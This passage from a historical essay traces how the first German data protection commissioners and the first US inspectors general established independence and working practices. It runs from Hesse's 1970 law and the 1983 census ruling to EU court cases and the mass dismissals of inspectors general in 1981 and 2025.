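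The law left much of the rest open. The State Chancellery, the premier's office, could lend the commissioner staff but did not have to. A serving civil servant could hold the post alongside another job. Agencies had to keep data away from unauthorised people, but the law gave little detail on how.

### Willi Birkelbach as adviser

The Landtag elected Willi Birkelbach on 8 June 1971, and he started the same day. He was a Social Democrat who had sat in the federal and European parliaments and then run the State Chancellery. He knew the ministries from the inside, so the government that proposed him probably expected the cooperative style he adopted.

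Birkelbach described his first months in office in the first annual report, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1972). His budget paid for one mid-ranking official and a typist. He left the official's job empty, found a lawyer and a young researcher to advise him, and borrowed two officials from other departments. He then asked for at least four professional staff and two typists, pointing out that the larger office would cost a fraction of one per cent of the roughly 80 million marks Hesse expected to spend each year on data processing.

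He began with an inventory of the state's computerized work. By the end of 1971, computers handled 157 administrative tasks completely and 87 partly, and officials planned to add about 250 more.

Legal scholars objected that a commissioner who could not give orders would achieve little. Birkelbach replied that under Hesse's constitution anyone who could give agencies orders would belong to the executive, and a ministry would have to answer for him in parliament. The supervisor would then be part of the organisation he supervised. On this view, the commissioner could be independent only because he could not give orders. Birkelbach called himself a "warner and adviser" to parliament and government, and he relied on the annual report to make breaches public. He added that the ministries had so far taken his suggestions seriously.

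He also warned that once the state had paid for expensive systems and reorganised its work around them, legislators would have far less freedom to add safeguards. Scholars would now call this an argument from path dependence.

The law prescribed no concrete measures, so Birkelbach had to work out standards himself, as he recalled in the *Vierter Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1975). In August 1974 he gave the Landtag a "fairness code" for handling information and a set of rules for data processing. He said agencies should publish what kinds of data they collected and why, let people see their own records, tell them whether they had to answer a question, and delete or block data they no longer needed. Most agencies were increasingly willing to cooperate, but some wanted him to decide individual cases for them, and he complained that they were pushing their responsibility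 onto him. After four years he was asking the legislature to write the rules into law and to widen his powers of inspection.

In October 1974 Birkelbach spent several days exchanging experiences with Sweden's Data Inspection Board, then the only other independent body of its kind. Swedish law required the board's permission for computer files on individuals. He nevertheless found that the two offices used largely the same measures to prevent misuse, which suggests that some of what he did came from the nature of the work.

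### Spiros Simitis and the census

Birkelbach resigned on 18 June 1975. His successor, Spiros Simitis, was a law professor in Frankfurt who had already influenced the office. Birkelbach's first report quoted a 1971 article in which Simitis argued that every computerised file must have safeguards from the start, not only after bitter experience. The two men's periods in office are therefore not independent of each other.

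In the *Fünfter Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1976), Simitis credited Birkelbach with giving the annual report its accepted form. He kept that form to show that a change of commissioner did not mean a change of principles. Like Birkelbach, he thought that a commissioner should prevent abuses by working with officials, and that a long list of violations was no measure of success. He also attached draft amendments to the 1970 law and pressed for a right for citizens to see their own data, which Birkelbach had wanted too. The *Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1977) included a proposal for a whole new act, and Hesse passed one in January 1978. Simitis deserves only part of the credit, because a 1977 federal data protection law overrode state law wherever the two covered the same ground, so Hesse had to revise its law anyway.

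Simitis became widely known through the national census planned for 1983. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, had allowed local authorities to use the answers to correct their resident registers. In the *Zwölfter Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1984), Simitis recalled that he and the federal commissioner had warned the Bundestag's interior committee in 1979 against mixing statistics and administration in this way. The committee ignored them, partly because local authorities wanted the data. He admitted that the commissioners went quiet once the law had passed, since they had no right to obstruct a statute, and that nobody had foreseen the public protest that followed.

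The states still had to issue their own rules for carrying out the census, so on 14 March 1983 Simitis sent the Landtag a special report listing his demands. A conference of federal and state commissioners adopted the same demands eight days later, and Hesse's government accepted almost all of them. The Federal Constitutional Court then asked him for written opinions, in March on whether to suspend the census and in July on the law itself. He told the judges that a law was unconstitutional if it let officials use statistical answers for administration and made respondents identifiable.

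The Court suspended the census in April and ruled on 15 December. In the English headnotes, published as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Translation of the Census Act Judgement* (2013), it derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution. People may in principle decide who receives their personal data and how it is used, and the state may restrict that right only for an overriding public interest. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act*, the judges accepted the census questions but required more safeguards in how officials carried out the count. They struck down the transfer of answers to local administration.

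Simitis contributed to the result, but others did too. The Court had already held in a 1969 decision on an earlier survey that the state may not catalogue a citizen's whole personality, and Birkelbach had quoted that decision in 1972. Scholars led by Wilhelm Steinmüller had developed the idea of informational self-determination in a 1971 study for the federal interior ministry. Simitis contributed an early warning, a workable list of demands and a legal argument close to the one the judges adopted. He wrote his account only weeks after winning, but the federal commissioner's report of the same month also credits the commissioners' joint resolution with a lasting effect on the decision.

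### Hans Peter Bull and the federal office

Simitis reportedly turned down the post of first federal commissioner because the government had cut the resources planned for it. The job went to Hans Peter Bull, a law professor from Hamburg and a Social Democrat. The government's draft of the federal law had not included a commissioner. Members of parliament added one in committee, partly because of the good experience in Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, as Bull explained in his first report, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (1979). Birkelbach's example therefore helped to create the federal office.

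The federal post was formally independent but was part of the interior ministry, which was also responsible for the federal police and domestic intelligence. The ministry's plan of autumn 1976 called for at least 36 staff, added in yearly instalments. By the end of 1978 Bull had 19 posts besides his own. That number is equally consistent with the account that his resources were cut and with the original schedule, and Bull thanked the minister warmly for his support.

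Bull used his first year to gain independence that the law had not given him. He bargained with the minister for a say in appointments, and the ministry accepted every candidate he proposed. In September 1978 his staff, who had outgrown the ministry's buildings, moved to offices of their own, and Bull noted that the distance emphasised his independence. He wrote to every federal minister offering advice, because he considered advising almost more important than inspecting. He also began to examine the intelligence services, which had the most reason to resent him.

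Accounts differ on when Bull's term ended, but *Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (1984), written by his successor, settles the dates. Bull received his certificate of appointment on 14 February 1978, so his five-year term ended in February 1983. He stayed on as a caretaker, as the law allowed, and left on 17 May 1983, one day after the president appointed the next commissioner. The Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl had replaced the Social Democrat Helmut Schmidt as chancellor the previous October. The law permitted one further term, but the new government did not give it to Bull. His protection against removal did not apply because nobody dismissed him.

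Bull's successor, Reinhold Baumann, was a career civil servant. He publicly denied that his arrival meant a change of direction and praised Bull's work. He put his own legal arguments about the census before the Constitutional Court and criticised the interior ministry's plans for a weaker data protection law. But his tone differed from Simitis's. When people feared that new machine-readable identity cards would let the state track them, Baumann issued a press statement to calm them and raised the gaps in the law with the ministry in private. Simitis told his parliament that the cards were unacceptable until strict rules on police data were in force.

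### Flaherty's comparison of five countries

In *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Societies* (1989), the historian David Flaherty examined how much such differences mattered. He compared West Germany, Sweden, France, Canada and the United States, focusing on government files. He read the laws and annual reports, and over several years interviewed commissioners, their staff and the officials they supervised.

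Flaherty's main conclusion was that a data protection law is not enough without a dedicated agency to make officials obey it. The United States had a privacy law from 1974 but no such agency, only loose supervision by the president's budget office, and he thought its protection was the weakest of the five countries for that reason. The comparison is limited because the United States was the only case without an agency and also differed from the other four in its courts and politics.

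Flaherty also found that an agency's legal powers did not reliably predict its results. Sweden and France made agencies ask permission or submit their plans for formal review, which produced a lot of paperwork. He thought the German commissioners, who could only advise, often had more effect because they could concentrate on the systems that mattered. This partly supports Birkelbach's reply to his critics.

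An office without strong powers depends heavily on its holder, and Flaherty thought temperament mattered greatly. He admired commissioners who would argue in public, Simitis above all. But he thought constant confrontation would lose them the cooperation they needed, while too much friendliness would lead them to legitimize surveillance. He said less about how to choose people with the right balance. He could try to strike that balance himself when he became British Columbia's first information and privacy commissioner in 1993.

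### Eric Howe and Peter Hustinx

Britain's Data Protection Act 1984 created a Data Protection Registrar and required organisations to register their computer files of personal data. Only a vote of both Houses of Parliament could remove the Registrar. The first Registrar, Eric Howe, came from the National Computing Centre, which promoted good computing practice, and served for ten years. Unlike Birkelbach, he oversaw private companies as well as government and could issue binding notices, subject to appeal to a tribunal.

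Registration took up much of Howe's effort, and he came to regard the system as too elaborate. His most important choice was to test his powers against large organisations. Credit reference agencies searched their records by address, so an applicant could be refused a loan because of the debts of a stranger who had once lived in the same house. Howe issued notices against the main agencies in 1990, and the tribunal upheld his objection but changed some of what he had ordered. He also challenged councils that collected more details than they needed for the poll tax, a new local tax on every adult. Registration shrank under later laws and became little more than a fee. His successors kept issuing notices, but the Act had provided for those from the start.

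Peter Hustinx had more room to interpret his mandate. In January 2004, after more than a decade leading the Dutch data protection authority, he became the first European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data. A 2001 EU regulation obliged the European Commission to consult him on proposals "relating to" the protection of people's data. In a policy paper of March 2005, Hustinx read this broadly, to cover not only laws about data protection itself but any proposal with a significant effect on personal data, such as laws on policing, migration or customs. He published his opinions, so legislators could see when the Commission had ignored them. In the same month, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, let him intervene in a dispute over sending airline passengers' data to the United States.

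His successors, Giovanni Buttarelli and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, kept the broad reading. The EU codified it in 2018 by replacing the 2001 regulation with one that requires the Commission to consult the supervisor whenever a proposal affects data protection.

### How judges came to protect the post

Birkelbach had accepted weak powers in exchange for independence. European law eventually gave commissioners both power and independence, and German governments resisted for reasons much like his. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required supervisors to act "with complete independence", but many German states left the supervision of private companies to ordinary government offices under a minister's control. When the European Commission sued, Germany argued that supervisors needed independence only from the companies they checked. It added that officials who can give citizens orders must answer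 to a minister, and through the minister to parliament, because otherwise no elected person would be responsible for them.

In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice rejected both arguments, against the advice of its advocate general. The judges reasoned that governments have an interest in how companies handle data, for instance when they want that data for taxation or policing. The risk of political influence alone was enough to breach the directive, since supervisors might adjust their decisions in advance to please the people above them. The judges answered the democratic objection by noting that parliament can still appoint the supervisors, define their powers by law and require them to report. Hesse had used all of those methods since 1970.

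The ruling also led to change in Hesse, where the Landtag made the commissioner responsible for private companies in spring 2011, including punishing their breaches, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)*. In a 2012 ruling against Austria, the Court of Justice looked more closely at daily arrangements. It objected that the Austrian authority's managing member was a federal official supervised by a superior and that its staff belonged to the chancellor's office. Birkelbach had borrowed his staff from a similar office, and Bull's had belonged to the interior ministry. Germany took its federal commissioner out of the ministry altogether from 2016.

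*Commission v Hungary* (2014) concerned a data protection commissioner whose term was cut short. András Jóri became Hungary's commissioner in September 2008 for six years. The Hungarian parliament replaced his office with a new authority from January 2012 and gave the leadership to someone else, almost three years before his term was due to end. Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions. The judges agreed that it could change the model, but held that it had to let the commissioner finish his term or follow the legal rules for ending it, because otherwise any government could threaten a supervisor with reorganisation, and the supervisor might obey in advance. The ruling came less than six months before Jóri's original term would have ended, too late to help him much.

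The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, codified most of this. Members of supervisory authorities must have terms of at least four years, and governments may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Each authority chooses its own staff, can order organisations to stop processing data and can impose fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. European commissioners therefore had strong protection from removal when the US Supreme Court took it away from most of their American counterparts in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

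Neither the regulation nor the rulings oblige a government to renew a commissioner's term. In 2024 the federal commissioner Ulrich Kelber, a Social Democrat who wanted to stay, left after some months as caretaker, although his own party led the government. The Bundestag elected Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider to succeed him. BfDI (2024), the federal commissioner's office, reported that on taking office she argued that data protection regulators should supervise AI because only they were completely independent. The federal coalition formed in 2025 planned to concentrate supervision under her, which could take from the states the authority over companies that Hesse gained in 2011. At EU level, Wiewiórowski's term ended in December 2024, and he too stayed on while the European Parliament and the member states backed different candidates.

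### Applying the four checks

The annual report is the practice people most readily credit to Birkelbach, but it fails the first check because the 1970 law required it and set the date. Other states copied the requirement. Bremen's first report, Schepp's *Erster Jahresbericht des Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (1979), met the same deadline of 31 March. In 2012, Hesse's government was still sending the Landtag a formal reply, the *Stellungnahme der Landesregierung betreffend den Vierzigsten Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (Hessische Landesregierung, 2012). Alexander Roßnagel, the seventh commissioner, presented the 51st report in the series, the *Einundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2023), which his office combined with its fifth report on freedom of information.

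Birkelbach chose to use the report to propose legislation and survey foreign laws as well as to list breaches. Simitis deliberately kept that form, and Bull also used his first report to suggest changes in the law and review other countries. But both were law professors and might have done so without Birkelbach's example. Nobody seems to have opposed the practice strongly enough to test it.

The preference for advice over orders has held up less well than its reputation suggests. The law in Hesse gave Birkelbach little choice, though Bull had more say in how he divided his time. Sweden's licences show that another approach was possible. Birkelbach asked for wider powers after four years, and the 2018 regulation gave every authority the power to issue orders and fines. Advice is still part of the job, but legislators no longer rely on it alone.

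Hesse's laws left commissioners free to choose how forcefully to argue, and the style that made the office famous came from its second holder, Simitis. He served for 16 years, had a professor's standing, and was in office when a census frightened the public. His predecessor, a politician who served four years with a handful of staff, had little chance of the same effect. Baumann's calmer approach to the identity cards shows that commissioners working under similar laws did not have to follow Simitis.

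Independence from instructions began as a clause in a statute, so it was not a precedent set by the first commissioners. In its 1983 ruling, the Constitutional Court treated independent commissioners as important to protecting the new right, which made the clause harder to repeal. Bull's efforts over staff and premises went beyond what the law gave him, and the law later moved in the same direction. But the European rulings against Germany and Austria did more than his example to bring about the 2016 change.

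Hustinx has the best claim to a lasting precedent. The law was ambiguous enough to allow a narrower reading, and two successors followed his reading before it became binding in 2018. His claim is weakest on the fourth check, because the Commission could ignore his opinions and so had little reason to resist consulting him.

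## The first inspectors general, from 1976

The German data protection commissioners worked to keep their distance from the ministries they supervised. American inspectors general, by contrast, work inside the agencies they oversee, on the agency's payroll and under the general supervision of its head, but they also report to Congress. This dual reporting began in 1976, and every department Congress proposed to include objected.

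The idea of inspectors general grew out of a fraud at the Department of Agriculture. Judy Kopff, an analyst at the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the case in the office's journal (GAO, 1980). Over nearly a decade, several federal agencies had looked into Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman, without sharing what they found. Estes gave the department financial statements that showed his net worth rising from $6 million to $13 million in about six months. An official in Dallas found this odd and sent the figures to the tax authorities, whose files showed Estes losing millions. The tax authorities did not tell the department. The government acted only in 1962, after a small-town newspaper editor reported that Estes had borrowed against fertiliser tanks that did not exist.

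Orville Freeman, the agriculture secretary, then put the department's auditors and investigators under one official, whom he called the inspector general. Freeman did this by administrative order, and in 1974 a later secretary, Earl Butz, abolished the office the same way.

### The 1976 office and the 1978 Act

L. H. Fountain, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina, chaired the House subcommittee that had investigated the Estes case. In 1974 and 1975 he turned to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which spent about $118 billion a year. His subcommittee found that the department's central investigative unit had ten investigators and a ten-year backlog, and needed permission from the secretary or under secretary to open a case, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Statutory Offices of Inspector General (Leadership and Resources)* (1981). It also found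 that most other fraud staff worked for the managers whose programmes they investigated.

President Ford signed the law giving the department an inspector general on 15 October 1976. Thomas Morris, an experienced federal manager, took the post in March 1977. His first annual report estimated that the department lost more than $7 billion a year to fraud, abuse and waste.

Fountain's subcommittee then examined other agencies. The Department of Transportation had 116 separate audit and investigative units. The Department of Labor had six trained criminal investigators for about $25 billion in annual spending. Lawyers at the Department of Agriculture had held 24 suspected fraud cases for more than six months before sending them to prosecutors. Congress created an inspector general for the new Department of Energy in 1977 and for twelve more agencies through the Inspector General Act of 1978,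 which the House passed by 388 votes to 6.

Under the Act, the president appoints each inspector general with the Senate's consent, based on ability in a field such as auditing, law or public administration and without regard to party. The agency head has general supervision over the inspector general but may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. Every six months the inspector general writes a report on serious problems, unfinished corrections, completed audits and the resulting prosecutions and convictions. The agency head must send it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not alter the text. The inspector general reports especially serious problems to the agency head at once, and the head must inform Congress within seven days.

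The president alone can remove an inspector general and must tell both houses of Congress why. The 1978 Act set no term of office and did not limit the reasons for removal, so inspectors general had much less protection than the nuclear commissioners.

### Objections to serving two masters

All twelve agencies opposed the bill, although most accepted that one official should run both audits and investigations. The Department of Justice saw a "serious constitutional problem" in requiring the president to give Congress reasons for removing an inspector general, and in sending inspectors general's reports to Congress without letting the agency change them. The worry was that these clauses would let Congress share control of executive officials, who answer to the president. The Office of Management and Budget adopted the same objection and added that the scheme was not sound public policy.

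Supporters of the bill replied that managers seldom volunteer bad news about their own programmes. A Senate committee report called this "a fact of life", because evidence of waste may embarrass the agency head or lead a programme to lose support in Congress. Congress would therefore remain uninformed if an official reported only to the agency head. Staff, however, would tell little to an official who reported only to Congress.

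President Carter came to support the bill in September 1978, after minor changes. Elliott Levitas, a Democrat on the committee, later said Carter did so only once it was clear that Congress would pass it. The Departments of Defense and Justice resisted for longer. In 1981 Defense wanted its secretary to be able to stop an inspector general from investigating particular matters. Justice would accept an inspector general only if the office stayed out of law enforcement, litigation and prisons, which make up nearly all of the department's work. Congress gave Defense an inspector general in 1982 and Justice one in 1988.

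Elmer Staats, who headed GAO, supported the idea but feared that the offices would concentrate on individual cases of fraud. He argued that most fraud against benefit programmes consisted of many people each taking a little, so an office that chased individual cases would never catch up. He thought it better to help managers build controls that prevented the losses. Staats wanted the title "Auditor and Inspector General" because the name "will set the tone for how they operate". Congress kept the shorter name, though the House committee wrote in its report that the offices must also audit efficiency and results.

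### Who the first twelve were

CIGIE's official list, *The First Inspectors General*, names the twelve people who first held the posts that the 1978 Act created. The table adds their earlier careers and what happened to them when the presidency changed.

| Agency | First inspector general | Earlier work | After the 1980 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Thomas McBride | Prosecutor and enforcement lawyer | Dismissed, then moved to Labor |
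| Commerce | Mary Bass | Lawyer for New York City and its Board of Higher Education | Dismissed |
| Community Services Administration | Frankie Freeman | Civil rights lawyer | Dismissed |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Inez Reid | Lawyer | Dismissed |
| General Services Administration | Kurt Muellenberg | Organised-crime prosecutor | Dismissed |
| Housing and Urban Development | Charles Dempsey | Career federal official | Dismissed, then reappointed |
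| Interior | June Gibbs Brown | Accountant and designer of financial systems | Dismissed, then moved to NASA |
| Labor | Marjorie Knowles | Law professor and government lawyer | Had resigned in May 1980 |
| NASA | Eldon Taylor | Public administrator | Retired in December 1980 |
| Small Business Administration | Paul Boucher | Naval investigator and Justice lawyer | Dismissed, then reappointed |
| Transportation | Frank Sato | Defence auditor | Dismissed, then moved to the Veterans Administration |
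| Veterans Administration | Allan Reynolds | Career federal official | Dismissed |

More of the first inspectors general came from law than from auditing, although most of the staff they took over were auditors. Kopff interviewed seven of these inspectors general in late 1979 and found that they had organised their offices quite differently.

Sato, who had spent almost 25 years in defence auditing, thought that about 90 per cent of an inspector general's work was audit. He reorganised his office so that officials running programmes in the field no longer controlled its staff. Muellenberg joined the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, during a corruption scandal. He set up a unit of seven lawyers, planned another with 80 specialist inspectors in subjects such as leasing and computers, and wanted 450 auditors. Taylor merged seven audit offices and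 four investigation offices into three regions. He wanted auditors, who follow documents, to sit beside investigators, who interview people.

Brown faced the clearest choice between audit and investigation. She started at Interior with six investigators and a backlog of 1,100 matters. Staffing limits kept her from hiring, so she converted seven vacant auditing posts into investigative ones. The backlog rose to 1,500 before falling to about 1,000. But the department's audit coverage was also very limited. In 13 years its auditors had examined parts of the accounts of only seven offshore oil and gas lessees, and recovered $10.8 million. About a thousand such lessees were paying the government $1.5 billion a year.

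None of the seven described a unit whose job was to judge whether programmes achieved their aims. Boucher, at the Small Business Administration, came closest when he invited employees to join a volunteer council that would look for weak points in particular programmes and suggest better controls. The inspector general's office at Health, Education and Welfare also ran quick field studies of how services reached the people they were meant for.

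Knowles said people ought to judge the offices over the long term rather than by the number of indictments, and Muellenberg agreed. All seven said they would not leave just because a new president had taken office. Sato saw no problem with staying, since fraud and waste "aren't Republican or Democrat".

### The dismissals of January 1981

President Reagan dismissed every inspector general on 20 January 1981, the day he took office. *Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President Pro Tempore* (Reagan, 1981) listed twelve agencies and gave the same reason for each, that a president needs the "fullest confidence" in such appointees. A separate letter covered the Department of Energy. Reagan invited the dismissed inspectors general to reapply in competition with other candidates.

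The White House acted in a hurry, without first reviewing anyone's performance or consulting members of Congress or the incoming agency heads. Most of the inspectors general received identical letters, dated the following day, that misspelt the signatory's middle name. One learned of her dismissal from the television news. Another had been retired for three weeks when he received his letter. Edwin Harper, the deputy budget director, told Fountain's subcommittee that it had been "humanitarian" to dismiss everyone rather than single out the weaker ones.

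Fountain wrote to Reagan on 23 January. He accepted that a president could replace an inspector general for performing badly or to appoint someone better. But he said that Congress had never meant new presidents to replace them all automatically, and that doing so made the offices look political. Reagan gave assurances in person to Fountain and to the chairman and senior Republican of the full committee. Fountain asked GAO to find out what had happened. GAO's *Review of Circumstances of the Mass Removal of Statutory Inspectors General* (1981) describes weeks of almost daily contact with the White House that produced no answers until Harper testified on 1 April.

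Replacing the inspectors general took much longer than the White House expected. By 20 May Reagan had sent the Senate three nominations for sixteen posts. Fountain announced another hearing, and twelve more nominations followed within three weeks. For at least four months no agency had a Senate-confirmed inspector general. The president's lawyer concluded that the acting inspectors general in eight departments had lost their authority after 30 days.

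Sources disagree about how many inspectors general were dismissed. GAO counted 15, and some later accounts give 16, which is the number of posts. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, also counts 15, including acting inspectors general. The House committee's table shows only 12 Senate-confirmed inspectors general whose service ended that day, because several posts were already vacant.

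Accounts also differ on whether Reagan reappointed five or six, and the dates in the committee's table explain the difference. On 26 March the White House announced that it would bring back Dempsey, Boucher, McBride, Sato and James Thomas of the Department of Education, the five that GAO counted as of 1 April. Brown became the sixth on 2 June, when he returned to NASA. Half of the twelve confirmed holders were therefore reappointed, three of them to their old agency. The administration acknowledged that a seventh had been outstanding but did not reappoint that person.

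The House committee praised Harper for the quality of the new nominees and was reassured that Reagan did not mean to make the offices partisan. But it thought the lasting damage would depend on whether people expected future administrations to replace the inspectors general too, since good candidates would avoid a post that ended with each presidency. Harper testified that he did not anticipate any future administration doing so.

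Reagan also created the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency on 26 March 1981, with Harper as chairman. Carter had set up a similar group of inspectors general and other officials in 1979. The council let the offices run joint projects, but about a dozen of these drew on the offices' scarce staff. It also linked the offices more closely to the budget office, which had opposed their existence four years earlier and still influenced how many people they could hire.

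### Charles Dempsey and June Gibbs Brown

Dempsey's office predated the 1978 Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had created it by administrative order in 1972, after scandals over subsidised housing, and the Act gave it a legal basis. Carter nominated Dempsey in February 1979. Reagan dismissed him, announced his return nine weeks later and sent him back to the same department.

Dempsey's standing in the new administration was high enough that the White House lent him to the Environmental Protection Agency in 1983 as temporary inspector general. He replaced Matthew Novick, Reagan's own appointee, whom the White House had forced out during a scandal over toxic-waste money. Dempsey left government in 1985.

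Brown moved between agencies more often. She had earned degrees in business and law at night over ten years while working and raising a family. She had also commented on the draft of the 1978 Act for an association of government accountants before anyone offered her a post under it. After Interior, she ran the inspector general's office at NASA until 1985, at Defense from 1987 to 1989, and from 1993 to 2001 at Health and Human Services, the successor to the department where the statutory posts began. Presidents Carter, Reagan and Clinton each nominated her.

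At Health and Human Services, her auditors drew a random sample of Medicare claims, obtained the medical records behind them and checked whether the programme should have paid. The offices of 1979 had lacked the staff to attempt this. From the errors, the auditors estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid about $23 billion in 1996, roughly 14 per cent of its fee-for-service spending. The estimate measured how well the whole payment system worked, which was much closer to Staats's idea of the job than a list of convicted doctors would have been.

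These careers are among the best evidence that the post could be a profession instead of a political reward, but they are evidence only about the people the White House chose to bring back. Bass, Freeman, Reid, Muellenberg and Reynolds did not return, and Harper's panel left no public account of how it evaluated them.

### Counting savings and convictions

By March 1981 the offices were describing their work mostly in numbers. For the six months ending that month, Dempsey's former office reported 277 cases referred for prosecution, 85 people or firms indicted and 50 convicted. It also reported $14.2 million in cash recoveries and $363.6 million in deficiencies and questionable items.

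The gap between the last two figures is typical. An auditor "questions" a cost when the records do not justify it, and programme managers then decide whether to ask for the money back. The Community Services Administration, which funded local anti-poverty groups, reviewed ten years of these decisions, covering $271 million in questioned costs. Managers had allowed 58 per cent, disallowed 25 per cent and not yet settled the remaining 17 per cent. An office that reports only questioned costs may therefore make its results look about four times as large as the sum its agency agreed to reclaim.

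In 1988 the House Committee on Government Operations published a review of the Act's first ten years. Congress amended the Act that year, increasing the number of inspectors general from a dozen to 57, according to Federal News Network's *Inspectors general, a good-government ‘experiment,’ celebrate 40 years of oversight*. The amendments also defined "questioned costs" and "funds put to better use", and required each semiannual report to give the total value of both in tables. "Funds put to better use" means money an agency could save by following the auditors' advice.

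The political scientist Paul Light thought these numbers were part of the problem. In his 1993 book *Monitoring Government* he distinguished three ways of holding an agency to account. Compliance monitoring means finding broken rules and punishing the people who broke them. Performance incentives reward good results. Capacity building gives an agency the staff, systems and programme designs it needs to do its job. Light argued that the inspectors general had settled into compliance monitoring because violations are easy to find and count, bring quick credit to presidents and members of Congress, and cost little to correct. A finding that Congress had designed a programme badly has none of these advantages. He also doubted that the government had become less vulnerable to fraud and waste as the offices grew.

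Events at Housing and Urban Development after Dempsey left support part of this. In the 1980s, officials there steered rental repair subsidies to developers with political connections. They could do so because the programme's rules gave them wide discretion over who received the money. Dempsey's successor, Paul Adams, had raised concerns in his semiannual reports, but the affair became a national scandal only in 1989, when he published an audit of the programme. Dual reporting had worked as the Act intended, but for years few people in Congress paid attention.

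Johnson and Newcomer (2019), in *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement*, give a less gloomy account. They note the usual claim that the offices return $17 for each dollar spent on them, and the $54.6 billion in potential savings and recoveries that the offices reported for 2017. They agree with Light that such figures miss much of what the offices do and may overstate some of it, but they also look for changes to agencies' policies and decisions, which are hard to value in dollars.

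They also explain the offices' behaviour differently. In their view, an inspector general responds to agency leaders, congressional committees, staff, prosecutors and journalists, who want different amounts of independence and cooperation. Offices with the same legal mission therefore adapt to their own agencies. If that is right, the habits of the first twelve inspectors general should matter less each year, because their successors answer to the current committee chairmen.

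The two accounts rest on different evidence. Johnson and Newcomer studied six offices in depth in 2014 and sent a survey to all 73 in 2016, but their main analysis uses the answers of 26 inspectors general, about a third of the total. They chose to reply and were describing their own work. Light wrote about the first decade and a half, when the offices were short of people, and he and the first inspectors general both cite that shortage as a cause. In 1981 the Community Services office reported that hiring freezes had forced it to drop its audits of efficiency and of programme results. The Commerce office could audit each part of its department's management only about once every 36 years. With so few auditors, an inspector general who wanted to study programme design would have had to drop work that the law required.

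### Staying on, from 1989 to 2022

Harper's prediction narrowly held at the next transition. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush asked all the inspectors general to resign, but backed down after members of Congress objected. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden did not dismiss them as a group on taking office. In 2019 Johnson and Newcomer described staying on through transitions as the normal practice, with 1981 as the only exception.

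In 2008 Congress strengthened the rules by requiring the president to give both houses written notice, with reasons, 30 days before removing an inspector general. This gave Congress time to protest before a dismissal took effect, but the law did not define an adequate reason. The law also replaced the 1981 council, and a second one for smaller agencies, with a statutory body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency.

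Presidents took advantage of this. In 2009 Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general for the agency that runs national volunteering programmes, and wrote that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. This standard wording, which explained almost nothing, came from Reagan's 1981 letter. After senators complained, the White House gave more detail. Walpin sued, and a federal appeals court held that the president's brief explanation had satisfied the law. In 2020 Trump used the same phrase to remove Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment.

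Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", for each removal. It also limited the president's choice of acting inspector general, in practice to people who already worked in an inspector general's office.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening. The White House notified them in two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities" and gave Congress no advance notice. Counts vary. The Partnership for Public Service found that Trump had removed 16 of the 26 presidentially appointed inspectors general who had carried over from the Biden administration. A congressional committee report summarised by Lawfare counted 17 that night and 19 within the following weeks.

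Reagan removed only Carter's appointees, but these dismissals included appointees of both parties. After the inspector general at the Export-Import Bank was also removed, the Partnership for Public Service found that Biden had appointed eight of those dismissed, Trump himself six, Obama two and George W. Bush one. The White House called the dismissed inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", a description that is hard to apply to the six Trump had chosen.

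Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February, including those for Defense, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*, they complained that Congress had received neither notice nor specific reasons. Government lawyers answered that such requirements interfere with the president's constitutional power to dismiss executive officials, essentially the same argument the Department of Justice had made in 1977.

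On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes declined to reinstate eight inspectors general whom Trump had fired. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* reported that she thought it "obvious" he had broken the Act, and that she wrote that the eight "deserved better from their government". But a court orders reinstatement only to prevent harm that money cannot repair, and she did not find any. If she put them back, the president could notify Congress, give reasons and remove them again 30 days later, perhaps keeping them on leave in the meantime. She did not consider the loss of 30 days of work to be irreparable harm.

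Judge Reyes postponed the back pay claim until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the trade commissioner's case. The June 2026 decision concerned officials whom a president could dismiss only for cause. Inspectors general never had that protection, so the decision did not directly settle whether Congress may require notice and reasons for their dismissal. In July, Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for judgment without a trial and to schedule a conference for late August.

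Some commentators defended the dismissals. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Inspector General Scandal That Wasn’t* argued that the president may remove nearly all inspectors general at will and that the notice rule is only a small obstacle. It also cited studies finding that the offices were not doing their job well. The article is largely right about the president's power, which is why the court would not reinstate anyone. The studies would have been a reason to examine individual offices, as the 2022 amendment required.

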